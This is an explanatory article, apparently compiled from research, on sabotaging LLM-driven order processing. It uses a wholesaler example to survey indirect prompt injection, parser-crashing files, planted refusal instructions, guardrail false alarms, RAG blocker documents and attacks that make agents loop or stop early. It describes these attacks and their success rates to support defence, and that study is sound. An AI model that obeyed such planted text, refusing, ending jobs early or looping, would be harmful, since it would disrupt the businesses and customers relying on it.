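# Sabotage of business systems through the files and messages that AI reads

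## What changes when a language model reads the files and messages a business receives?

Many businesses use a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text, to read the orders, invoices, support tickets and emails they receive from outside. The model identifies the request in each document, and other software acts on it by booking an order, scheduling a payment or closing a ticket. Because outsiders write these documents, an outsider can write one that stops or slows the process, or leads the system to change or delete records. Such sabotage differs from data theft because the attacker aims to disrupt the business, for example by keeping orders from shipping or making the accounts wrong, rather than to copy information such as the customer list.

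Malformed files crashed business software and fraudsters sent false invoices long before businesses connected LLMs to their mailboxes. An LLM is a new kind of component in these systems because its behaviour depends on the meaning of text that strangers write.

### One order, from the mailbox to the lorry

Suppose a wholesaler of cleaning supplies receives 600 orders in a ten-hour day, all by email, as PDFs and spreadsheets that every customer lays out differently. A café sends a PDF order for 40 tubs of detergent. The mail software puts the message into a queue, a list of jobs waiting to be processed, and a program called a worker takes it out. The worker uses a parser, software that decodes a file format, to turn the PDF into plain characters. It then sends those characters to the LLM, with an instruction from the wholesaler's developers to fill in a form with the customer number, the items,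 the quantities, the address and the delivery date.

Ordinary code checks that the customer on the form exists, that the item numbers are in the catalogue and that the quantity is a whole number below some limit. If the form passes, the worker writes the order into the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which holds the company's orders, stock, invoices and accounts. Warehouse staff pick the goods from a list that the ERP system produces, and a lorry takes them to the café.

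One worker takes 20 seconds to take an order from the queue and record it in the ERP system. Orders arrive at an average of one a minute, so a single worker is busy a third of the time and the wholesaler has little reason to pay for another. When a step fails, perhaps because the ERP system is restarting, the order goes back into the queue and the worker tries again later. Engineers build in retries because many faults are temporary, but retrying doesn't help with a poison message, which is an order that fails on every attempt.

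| Stage | Who determines its content |
|---|---|
| Mailbox and queue | Anyone who has the wholesaler's email address |
| Text extraction | The sender supplies the file; a software supplier maintains the parser |
| LLM | The developers write the instruction; the sender writes most of the remaining text |
| Validation | The developers write the rules; the LLM supplies the values, which it takes from the sender's text |
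| ERP system | Staff, and the worker through an account of its own |
| Dispatch | Warehouse staff, who follow the ERP system's list |

On an organisation chart, the sender has access only to the mailbox. The sender's words still pass through the whole system, and a delivery note from the PDF may end up on the driver's sheet. A conventional web form would carry the words just as far, but its code would copy the note without reacting to its meaning.

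Customers do not always give item numbers. A café owner may ask for "the same blue tubs as in March", so the wholesaler adds a retrieval system. It searches a document store and passes what it finds to the model along with the order. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The store holds the catalogue, which purchasing staff maintain, and past correspondence, which customers wrote. The model can therefore read an email that somebody sent in March while it processes someone else's order in June.

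The wholesaler can also let the model choose actions. The model produces a tool call, a request such as "update this order" that other software executes. An agent is an LLM that makes such calls in a series of steps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop in which software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance, by calling the function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. The wholesaler might use an agent for awkward mail, such as a customer's request to halve yesterday's order and move the delivery to Friday. The agent would find the order, change it, check the stock and send a reply.

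The agent version exposes the business more than the form-filling version does. In the form-filling version, a misled model can fill in a form wrongly, but the validation code still has to accept the form. In the agent version, the model's output determines which records change. Agents also inherit the vulnerabilities of their underlying LLM, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in several countries.

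### Why instructions and data do not stay apart

An LLM receives the developers' instruction, the retrieved passages and the customer's document as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. Training can make a model favour the developers' part of the sequence, but no component enforces that preference. Text in a document that reads like an instruction may therefore change what the model does.

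*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) reports that a team at the company Preamble found this weakness and reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". Riley Goodside later published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, abandoned a translation because the text contained a command to do something else. A day after that, the developer Willison (2022) named the weakness "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

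Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in the language SQL, and a careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input, such as a name from a web form, between quotation marks in a prewritten command. A visitor can then enter a name that contains a closing quotation mark followed by their own command, which may delete a table. Developers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database engine then treats the name as a name, whatever characters it contains.

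In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for the instruction and another for the data. A correspondent pointed out that an OpenAI model already had both slots, and that text in the data slot could still override the instruction. By April 2023 Willison thought this separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the LLMs of the time.

In December 2025 David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), why the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. Parameterised queries enforce this existing difference. An LLM has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to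 give priority to instructions, mark the untrusted text or run a detector over it, but according to David C, these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

Vassilev and colleagues, writing nine months earlier, had called the flaw similar to the one that underlies SQL injection. David C agrees that in both cases a system treats untrusted data as an instruction, but he objects to the comparison because developers infer from it that a cure exists. He recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build LLMs into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection. He says only that there is "a good chance" no full fix will arrive, and the caution is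 warranted because his conclusion rests on how present models work, not on a proof about every possible model.

The wholesaler faces a problem beyond hidden commands, because an order is itself a request. A customer's email might say "Leave out the gloves if you have no large ones", and the system is of little use unless the model acts on such instructions. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), a warning from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), texts between people both inform and command, and LLMs bring this ambiguity into computing. The developers therefore cannot simply tell the model to ignore every instruction in a document. They need it to separate the requests a customer may make from those a customer may not, and it has to do this by reading text that the attacker wrote.

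David C proposes a different comparison, to the confused deputy. This is a program that has privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The wholesaler's worker fits this description well because its account in the ERP system can create and alter orders for every customer, while a stranger with an email address can alter none. If the stranger's email leads the worker to cancel a rival café's order, the ERP system receives a well-formed request from an account with the right to make it. Nobody has stolen a password, and the access log looks normal.

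Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check each request against the rights of the person who made it. David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" because designers can make confusion rarer and less damaging but cannot rule it out. He advises them to use ordinary code to limit what a misled model can do, and adds that an LLM may be wrong for the job if the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

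### Three ways in

An attacker can use a hostile document to exploit the model or the parser. The attack can also succeed when every part of the system works as designed.

A planted instruction is text that an attacker puts in data the model will read, to change what the model does. The technical term is indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker has no access to the AI system itself. David C describes a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. People who open the document may not notice the line. The BSI mentions text in font size zero, and encodings that are easy for an LLM to interpret but not for a person. An order in the wholesaler's mailbox could contain the same line in white letters at the bottom.

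A crafted file is designed to make some part of the system fail when it reads the file. For instance, a PDF's internal structure can exhaust the parser's memory, and the LLM may never receive any of the text. Language models still affect this risk indirectly. Because an LLM can handle almost any layout, the wholesaler can accept whatever its customers like to send, and each additional format needs another parser. A security review that considers only the AI model will overlook such files. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which excludes crashing a PDF reader. They also write that protecting AI systems will require established secure software development practices as well as defences specific to machine learning.

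An attacker can also send false data that look ordinary, such as an order for 400 tubs in the name of a real café, with a plausible address. The order contains no planted instruction and does not break the parser. The model extracts the fields correctly, the validation code finds a known customer and a permitted quantity, and the warehouse reserves stock that other customers needed. A more capable model would extract the same false order. To catch it, the wholesaler has to check it against information the sender does not control, such as the café's usual quantities or the owner's answer by telephone.

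The line between false data and planted instructions is less clear than their definitions suggest. A candidate who invents a degree supplies false data, and one who hides a line for the screening model plants an instruction. A sentence in an order claiming that the customer now has unlimited credit is harder to classify. It is phrased as a statement, but it acts as a command if it leads the model to skip a credit check, again because an LLM has no separate channels for data and instructions.

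### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers traditionally sort harm into three categories: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues apply nearly the same scheme to generative AI, but they replace "confidentiality" with "privacy" and add a fourth category, misuse, for attempts to get around the restrictions that an AI system's owner has placed on it. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted information. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker's. In an availability breakdown, the attacker keeps other users or processes from getting timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions.

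A competitor who obtains the wholesaler's price list has breached confidentiality. One who gets the system to change the café's order from 40 tubs to 4 has breached integrity, and one who keeps the day's orders stuck in the queue has attacked availability.

The NIST definition of integrity covers the AI system and its output. Businesses tend to use the word for their records, which have integrity if they are correct and only those authorized to change them have done so. An attacker can corrupt the model's output without corrupting a record. For example, a planted instruction might make the model write "4" on a form, which the validation code then rejects because the café always orders in tens. The damage reaches the accounts only when software writes the model's output into the ERP system, and the designers decide when that happens.

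The taxonomy also sorts attackers by what they can control. Some can alter the training data or the model, and some can query the model. An attacker who plants instructions needs only what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to modify documents, web pages or other material that the system takes in while it runs. This is easy to get for most business systems, and at the wholesaler an attacker only has to send an email. Vassilev and colleagues add that the victim is often the system's legitimate user, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker.

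### The first demonstrations and the German warning

In most early examples of prompt injection, users attacked the model they were typing into. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and listed availability among its targets. They also said attackers could exploit automated data pipelines that run with little oversight, which fairly describes the wholesaler's order desk.

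The researchers tested two kinds of system. For controlled tests, they built mock applications on OpenAI models, with tools to search, read and send email, and store notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing could reach the outside world. In one of these tests, an email led the model to send the same planted text to other people in the address book. The researchers also tested a real product, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. They placed instructions in invisible comments on web pages stored on their own computer, then opened the pages in a browser whose sidebar passed the content to the chatbot.

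Greshake and colleagues tried the availability attacks only on Bing Chat. An instruction to do lengthy background work before answering often made the chatbot time out without replying. Another exploited a control marker that the chatbot could not print, and the chatbot often returned links with no text. An instruction not to use the search function often worked, though not consistently. The researchers also had the chatbot corrupt its own search queries by replacing letters with lookalikes. The queries still looked right but fetched useless results, and the chatbot sometimes made up an answer and cited the irrelevant pages in support. The researchers classed this as an availability attack because the invented answer was a by-product of a broken search, but it would also have been an integrity problem for a business that relied on the answer.

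These trials showed that such attacks were possible on one product of early 2023, but not how often they worked, because Greshake and colleagues reported no success rates and left systematic measurement to later research. They did say that the planted texts were easy to write and often worked at the first attempt. But in a further experiment with a code-completion tool, the planted text lost much of its effect when it was placed inside a larger application, which suggests that surrounding material can weaken an attack.

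Germany's cybersecurity authority, the BSI, warned on 18 July 2023 that indirect prompt injection is an intrinsic weakness of LLMs. It judged the published examples credible and said it had reproduced some of them. It knew of no reliable countermeasure that did not also limit what the systems could do. It expected the consequences to be greater where an LLM acts partly on its own and can take critical actions without a person's approval.

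Attacks on availability have had less attention than theft in the years since. Rehberger's collection of his own published exploits against commercial products lists eight scenarios for the loss of confidentiality and three for the loss of availability. In one of the three, an instruction planted in an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant refuse to summarise that email. An employee can then open the email and read it, but the wholesaler's AI worker has no such fallback unless its designers built one.

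## How can one file or message stop orders from being processed?

When the wholesaler's system fails on an order, the failure usually affects only the sender. If a stranger's PDF breaks the parser, the stranger's order fails, but the café still gets its 40 tubs of detergent. To disrupt the business, an attacker needs the failure to reach other people's orders. It can spread because every order waits in the same queue for the same worker. It can also spread through text that the system keeps, such as an old email in the document store. Or the attacker may get text that causes the failure into a file that a genuine customer sends, such as an order template found on a website.

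### Files that break the parser

A crafted file can make the parser crash or hang before the LLM receives anything, so a better LLM would not prevent either. The parser crashes if, for instance, it runs out of memory while unpacking a small file into an enormous one. It hangs if the file's internal structure creates far more work than is usual for its number of pages, or work that never ends. A crash is over in seconds, but a hang lasts until a timeout, the limit developers set on how long a step may run. Without a timeout, it can last until somebody restarts the program.

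A parser is ordinary code that normally handles a given file the same way each time, so a file that hangs it once will probably hang it on later attempts too. Such a file is called a poison message, and each retry adds to the damage.

At the wholesaler, one file that hangs the parser would cause only a minor delay. Sixty orders arrive in an hour and each takes 20 seconds, so they use 1,200 of the worker's 3,600 seconds. Suppose the developers allow five attempts per order and a timeout of 120 seconds per attempt. The worker then spends 600 seconds on the file before giving up. If the attempts follow one another directly, ten genuine orders pile up in the meantime, and the worker clears the backlog in about five minutes.

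Four of them in an hour use 2,400 seconds, which is all the time the worker had to spare. That is 40 emails in a ten-hour day that also brings 600 real orders. A fifth file each hour gives the worker ten minutes more work per hour than it can do, and by closing time it is 100 minutes behind. The numbers depend heavily on settings that the developers may have chosen without an attacker in mind:

| What happens to the file | Worker's time per file | Files an hour that use up the spare 2,400 seconds |
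|---|---|---|
| Parser hangs; five attempts, 120-second timeout | 600 seconds | 4 |
| Parser hangs; five attempts, 30-second timeout | 150 seconds | 16 |
| Parser crashes after 2 seconds; five attempts | 10 seconds | 240 |
| Any failure; unlimited attempts, strict ordering | All of it | 1 |

The last row describes a queue in which no item may overtake another. The wholesaler might need this rule because an email that halves yesterday's order makes no sense until the system has recorded that order. But if the developers also set no limit on attempts, the worker will keep retrying a single failing email, and every later order will wait until a person removes that email.

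Unlimited retries do less harm if a failing file goes to the back of the queue, because the orders behind it can then get through. But the file stays in the queue and takes up time in every round. If 20 files each hang the worker for two minutes and the genuine orders take 20 minutes, a round lasts an hour, and an order may wait that long for its turn. Engineers usually prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and then moving the failing file to a quarantine queue.

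### The air traffic control failure of August 2023

One file can stop a large system even when no attacker or AI model is involved. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan halted automatic flight-plan processing at NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control.

The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, was valid. Its route included two navigation points, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy, that share the code DVL. When NATS's software tried to work out which part of the route crossed British airspace, it matched the wrong DVL. It could not produce a sensible route from the result, so it shut down, as designed, to avoid giving controllers unreliable data. The backup system took over, but it ran the same software and received the same plan, so it shut down too. Both systems stopped within about 20 seconds.

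Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and NATS restricted air traffic to what its controllers could manage safely. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to an independent review published in November 2024 by the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator.

If a second worker at the wholesaler ran the same parser and took over the file that the first had failed on, it would offer as little protection as the NATS backup did. It would add capacity, but a poison message in a strictly ordered queue would stop both workers. The wholesaler can set one strange PDF aside for a clerk and keep processing other orders. NATS had a harder choice, because controllers need to know about every aircraft.

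### Refusals and empty answers

If the parser succeeds, the text goes to the model, and a planted instruction can lead the model to return nothing useful. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* on seven services: ChatGPT 4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity, Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi. They placed one plainly worded instruction in the middle of an otherwise harmless Word file, uploaded the file through each service's ordinary website and asked for something simple, such as a summary. In one version, the instruction told the model to reply only that a formatting problem prevented it from processing the document.

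Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi gave this false excuse, while the other four services ignored the instruction. The results were the same when the researchers asked for an irrelevant sentence instead of the summary. More services followed the instruction when it still let them say something about the document. Four directed the reader to another website, and five described the document as worthless.

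Lian and colleagues call their attacks highly effective against most of the services. That claim fits the attacks that slanted descriptions better than the ones that suppressed summaries, because the latter worked on only a minority of the services. They report whether each attack worked on each service but give no success rates, and they mention that Kimi's answers varied between identical trials. The services were also chatbots from 2025, each used by a person who could open the file and check.

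The wholesaler's worker responds to a refusal differently depending on whether its code recognises it. A refusal arrives as a normal reply, without the error that a crashed parser would produce and other software could detect. In the form-filling version, the validation code rejects the reply because it contains no customer number, and the worker may then try again. Five attempts at 20 seconds each take 100 seconds, so 24 such orders an hour would use up the worker's spare time. A retry is more likely to succeed here than with a broken parser, because a model can respond differently to the same text, as Kimi did. In the agent version there may be no form to check, and the agent may send the refusal to the customer and close the job.

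Lian and colleagues had in mind a victim who uploads a file that someone else prepared. This kind of attack could hurt the wholesaler without filling its queue. If a hundred cafés used an order template containing a hidden instruction, their orders would fail one by one, and each café would think the wholesaler couldn't read its file.

### Unreadable output and tasks that end early

The model may also do most of the job but return a result that the next program cannot use. Suppose the wholesaler's model fills in its form as JSON, a text format that uses brackets, commas and quotation marks to show where each field begins and ends. A missing bracket can make the form unreadable to the validation code, even if the quantities are correct. An attacker might cause this by planting an instruction to use a different layout or add a comment before the form. Many model suppliers let developers restrict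 the output to valid JSON, which prevents most of these faults, but a valid form can still have empty fields.

An agent can also stop too soon. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's run as ending when the model's output indicates that the work is finished or when the agent reaches a maximum number of steps. If text in an email leads the model to announce that it has finished, the software ends the run, even if the agent has looked up the order but not yet changed it.

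This may be harder to notice than a crash. The software treats the job as complete, so it doesn't retry it or report an error, and the wholesaler may not learn of the problem until the café asks where its delivery is.

Bazinska and colleagues' list of denial-of-service goals includes malformed output, early termination, blocking normal operation, hijacking content so that the model talks only about a chosen subject, and using excessive resources, for example through endless loops. They then built a benchmark, b3, to compare the security of the models inside agents. Only one of its ten scenarios has a denial-of-service goal.

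In that scenario, a chatbot named MindfulChat keeps a memory of earlier conversations with its user. The attacker has inserted text into this memory to make the chatbot talk only about Winnie-the-Pooh. Software scores each answer between 0 and 1 by how close its sentences are in meaning to a short description of the bear, his friends and their adventures, and it marks down very short answers.

The attacks came from 947 people who played a hacking game built around the ten scenarios. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers selected the 21 strongest for each scenario and ran each against every model five times at each of three levels of defence. Each model therefore had 315 trials in the Winnie-the-Pooh scenario.

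These attacks are strong, but they provide little evidence about order desks. No scenario tests malformed output or early termination. Each of the 34 models has an overall score averaged across ten scenarios, nine of which concern other goals, such as stealing data or inserting a phishing link. Bazinska and colleagues also found that the models' ranking changed with the type of task, so a business cannot assume that the model with the best overall score is the hardest to stop.

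The scenario shows how one message can affect later work. The attacker writes to the memory once, and the text appears in every new conversation the user starts. If the wholesaler's agent keeps separate notes on each customer, a hostile sentence in the café's notes will reach the model with every order the café places, or with every customer's orders if they all share one set of notes.

### Guardrails that block legitimate work

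Many businesses add a guardrail, which is a filter or second model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Every guardrail makes some mistakes. At a cleaning wholesaler, for example, a filter that looks for dangerous chemicals may block an order for bleach and drain cleaner. An attacker can try to cause such false alarms.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short strings of text that would make a guardrail reject harmless requests. They started with an unsafe request. A program then replaced and deleted parts of it, keeping versions that were shorter and less obviously harmful but that the guardrail still rejected. The researchers added the resulting strings to ordinary requests, including general questions, mathematics and programming tasks.

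Adding about 30 characters to safe requests made Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, reject more than 97% of them. In this test, the program had access to the guardrail's internal parameters, which is realistic because Meta publishes them. Without that access, strings placed at the end of the request still made Llama Guard 3 reject about 85%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a general model with safety training, rejected 53%, and the newer GPT-4o rejected 16%. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

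Zhang and his co-authors suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons step by step. This explanation is doubtful, because OpenAI designed its o-series models, but not GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. The figures are good evidence that a guardrail that catches harmful text can still block nearly everything when somebody tampers with its input. But they come from an earlier generation of systems, so they are weak evidence about the guardrail a business might buy in late 2026.

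The attack also needs more access than a stranger with an email address has. The researchers assumed that the attacker could change the prompt template, the standard text that software adds to every request, perhaps through a software flaw or by persuading users to install a bad template. A string in the template could therefore block everybody's requests. At the wholesaler, the developers write the template, so a stranger who puts the string into an order will normally block only that order. The string was also less effective in long requests than in short ones, and at a random position than at a fixed one.

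A forced false alarm can block other people's orders when the guardrail checks several people's text together. If the retrieval system adds an old email to each order for blue tubs and the guardrail examines the combined text, a string in that email could block all those orders. The system might also suspend a customer after several alarms. An attacker could then get the café suspended by sending messages in its name that trigger the guardrail.

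### Documents that jam a retrieval system

An attacker has the best chance of stopping other people's work with one message if that message gets into the document store. It only has to be stored once, and the retrieval system will then deliver it to the model whenever a question seems to match it.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) called such a text a blocker document in *Machine Against the RAG*. It has two parts. The first repeats the question the attacker wants to block, because retrieval systems look for passages similar to the question. This was enough to get over 97% of the blockers into the five passages the model received. The second part makes the model decline to answer, even if the other four passages contain the answer.

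The simplest second part is a command to ignore the other passages. The researchers also developed one that contains no command. Their program changed a meaningless string one token at a time, put each version in the store, asked the question and kept the version whose answer came closest to a refusal. The result looks like gibberish to a person.

They tested this on six small open models, using 100 questions from each of two public collections and excluding any that a model had failed to answer before the attack. One blocker stopped answers to between 28% and 73% of the remaining questions, depending on the model and the set-up. The plain command stopped more in many cases, up to 90% on one collection.

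The method has practical limits. The search took 160 rounds on average with 32 new versions in each, so the attacker had to send the target system around 5,000 questions to make a single blocker, which an operator should notice. Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another, and on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they stopped between 0% and 13% of the questions. Running the search directly against GPT-4o stopped one question out of ten. Rewording the question reduced the success rate to 16% or less, because the attacker had prepared the blocker for one exact wording.

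That last weakness may matter less in a business than in a laboratory because software, unlike people, often repeats a question in the same words. If the wholesaler's developers wrote a fixed question such as "What are this customer's delivery terms?", the system will send it unchanged hundreds of times a day. Shafran and colleagues point out that fixed wordings are common in practice. The blocker also didn't affect unrelated questions, which makes it useful to someone who wants to stop one product line or one rival while the rest of the business looks healthy.

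Among the small models that Shafran and colleagues compared, Llama-2-7B ranked first for overall trustworthiness on one public safety ranking but was the easiest to jam. They suggest that a model that readily declines risky questions is easier to push into declining harmless ones, although a comparison of three small models cannot establish this.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that exploits models' training to refuse dangerous requests. The attacker plants a document that diverts the model from the user's question to a request for dangerous information. The model refuses that request and leaves the user's harmless question unanswered. In tests of eight models on one collection of questions, the attack blocked between 65% and 97% of answers, depending on the model. It blocked 79% of GPT-4's answers on that collection and about 25%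 on each of the other two.

The high figures come from a collection on which the system already did poorly before the attack. Suo and colleagues excluded the questions it could not answer at that stage, which made up 43% of that collection and 13% of each of the others. If a model is already close to not answering a question, a weak attack may be enough to stop it.

Newer models resist both methods better. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated them on nine models, with and without a filter that removes suspected prompt injections. For comparison, they included PoisonedRAG, an older method designed to plant wrong answers. The table gives the share of questions blocked in one collection for an older, smaller model and for GPT-5.2.

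| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with filter | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker documents (Shafran and colleagues) | 63.7% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| MutedRAG (Suo and colleagues) | 74.8% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 45.6% | 40.1% | 42.8% | 28.7% |

The filter worked well against gibberish and open commands. It was much less effective against PoisonedRAG, which relies on false statements about the subject of the question. Better models didn't help much against PoisonedRAG either, since GPT-5.2 did almost as badly as the small Llama model without the filter.

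Li and colleagues built their own attack, TabooRAG, on the same weakness. It plants a document that describes an invented risk or restriction related to the question, such as a court order that forbids disclosing the answer. The document contains no command, but the model declines to answer, as it might if the restriction were real. Because developers train different models to avoid similar risks, the researchers could prepare the document on their own model and then use it against a system they had never queried. They therefore didn't need the thousands of suspicious queries that the earlier method required. With the filter in place, TabooRAG blocked 67.3% more questions than the best of the older attacks, averaged over the settings they tested. This is a relative gain, so if an older attack blocked 30 questions in 100, an attack with that advantage would block about 50.

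At the wholesaler, the equivalent would be a false notice in the document store that the manufacturer has recalled the blue tubs. A model that reads the notice and stops the orders has made no obvious mistake, and a conscientious clerk might do the same. The wholesaler needs to know who wrote the notice and cannot tell from the text alone.

When a model refuses to answer, people can see that something is wrong. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to be harder to notice. The planted documents invent disagreements between sources, so that the model writes a fluent, relevant reply without committing to an answer. A program improved each document over several rounds, using an LLM to rate how useful the resulting answers were. The attack produced these noncommittal answers more than 79% of the time and outright refusals less than 15% of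 the time. Most of the tests used Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, which were old and small by 2026. The researchers report that the documents also worked on commercial models, which they tested less.

Suppose a café asks for the same tubs as in March and such a document is among the files the model searches. The model might reply that the records of the March order conflict and that several products could match. No program has crashed, and a search of the logs for refusals would find nothing. The order waits for a clerk, who will probably think the conflict comes from poor filing.

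## How can planted text make an AI system too slow or too costly to run?

A hostile document can do damage without making an order fail. If it makes the model work ten times as long as usual, the café still gets its 40 tubs, but later orders are delayed and the wholesaler pays for the extra computing time. A few sentences can be enough to cause this, because the amount of work an LLM does depends on what a text means as well as on its length.

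### Why one order can cost more than another

Companies that sell access to LLMs usually charge by the token, for what the model reads and for what it writes. Writing takes most of the time, because the model produces its output one token after another. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a document that poses a hard problem makes them write more. In the wholesaler's form-filling version, the software calls the model only once per order, which limits how much time and cost a document can add.

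An agent's costs vary far more, because the software calls the model again after every tool call. The model keeps no memory between these calls, so the software normally sends it the whole history of the job each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the simplest case. If the first call contains P tokens and every tool result adds T tokens, a job with N calls to the model reads this many tokens in total:

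N × P + (N × (N − 1) / 2) × T

If the first call at the wholesaler contains 1,000 tokens and each result adds 500 to every later call, the model reads 10,000 tokens in a job with 5 calls and 115,000 in a job with 20. Four times as many calls therefore mean more than eleven times as much reading. Many suppliers charge less for text that the model has just read, which reduces the extra cost but does not remove it.

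### How many slow orders it takes

The wholesaler's worker has 2,400 spare seconds an hour. An order that takes ten times as long as usual uses 200 seconds instead of 20, an increase of 180. Thirteen such orders an hour, or about 22% of the 60 that arrive, use nearly all the spare time, and a fourteenth puts the worker behind. If the attacker sends extra messages instead of interfering with customers' orders, each message takes all of its 200 seconds from the spare time, so twelve an hour use it up.

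| Slowdown of an affected order | Time it takes | Affected orders an hour that fill the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 60 seconds | 60 (all of them) |
| 5 times | 100 seconds | 30 |
| 10 times | 200 seconds | 13 |
| 30 times | 600 seconds | 4 |

The wholesaler can absorb more slow orders than a busier company could, because its worker is idle two-thirds of the time. If business grew until the worker was busy 80% of the time, it would handle 144 orders an hour and have 720 seconds to spare. Four orders slowed tenfold, less than 3% of the total, would use up that spare time.

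To slow down customers' orders, the attacker needs text that the AI will read while handling many of those orders, such as an old email in the document store or a hidden line in a shared order template.

### Agents that carry on after the job is done

Planted text can keep an agent running after its job is done by leading the model to say that it hasn't finished. It can also end a job too early by leading the model to announce that it has.

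In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility on agents built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. They assumed an attacker who can put text into a page or document that the agent will read and who knows what kind of task the agent does, but who cannot see the agent's instructions or change its code. They devised ten types of text, including false reports of how much work remained, invented rules that required more checking, and praise that encouraged the agent to continue. They tried these on 60 tasks from GAIA, a public collection of questions that take several steps to answer.

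With the planted text, the agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as they did without it. GLM-5 was the most resistant, taking 1.31 times as many steps, and GPT-4o-mini was the least resistant, taking 3.50 times as many.

The researchers then wrote a program, LoopTrap, that tailors the text to the target agent. It first asks the agent a few trivial questions to find out which types of text prolong its work. It then writes a text for the specific task and revises it after each failure. LoopTrap raised the average to 3.57 times as many steps and 3.93 times as many tokens, with a peak of 25 times as many steps.

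In one task, an agent had to find which two capitals in South-East Asia lie furthest apart, which normally took it six steps. A generic text about thoroughness added one step. A text that mentioned the capitals and the distances between them led the agent to search six websites for a table of distances, and the agent took 24 steps to reach the same answer.

A stranger with an email address could not easily match the higher figures, because LoopTrap had up to 20 rounds for each pairing of agent and task, with up to three attempts in each round, and could read the agent's reasoning and actions after a failure. The average of 2.33 comes closer to what an attacker could do without that feedback. If time rises in proportion to the number of steps, that would not keep the wholesaler's worker fully occupied even if every order were affected, though it would fully occupy a busier one. The tests also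 used simulated tools, and Xu and colleagues counted steps but did not systematically check the answers.

Tasks with a clear end were harder to prolong. Text that claimed authority made agents take 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions but only 1.68 times as many on mathematics questions, where an agent can check its result. Booking an order also has a clear end, since ordinary code can check whether the order is in the ERP system, but there is no such test for a task like "Resolve this customer's complaint".

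Developers can also limit the number of steps an agent takes, and the main software frameworks for building agents have a setting for this. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for loops that can repeat a costly action without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 repositories of agent code. It reported 74 suspected faults, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

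In one of these projects, Bisheng, the code kept calling the model as long as its output included another web search request. The code added each search to the history and set no limit on the number of searches or the time. Developers can also put a limit in the wrong place, so that it stops an inner loop while the outer one continues. According to Hou and colleagues, an attacker can trigger such faults through ordinary inputs, including documents and support tickets.

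The 47 projects make up 0.7% of those scanned, but the true share of agents at risk may be higher. The manual check showed that most of the program's reports were right, but it did not measure how many faults the program missed. The program also does not detect agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. An agent with a limit of 200 steps still counts as having a limit, although a five-step job could then run to 40 times its normal length.

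### Extra reasoning that leaves the answer correct

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to slow agents down without changing the outcome of their tasks. The attack has two parts because agents' software often shortens web pages and emails before the model reads them, which could remove parts of a long planted text. First, a short string in an email or web page leads the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. That page contains a demanding reasoning problem and text that makes the model reason at length in later steps too. That text continues to have an effect because the software sends the model the whole history at every step.

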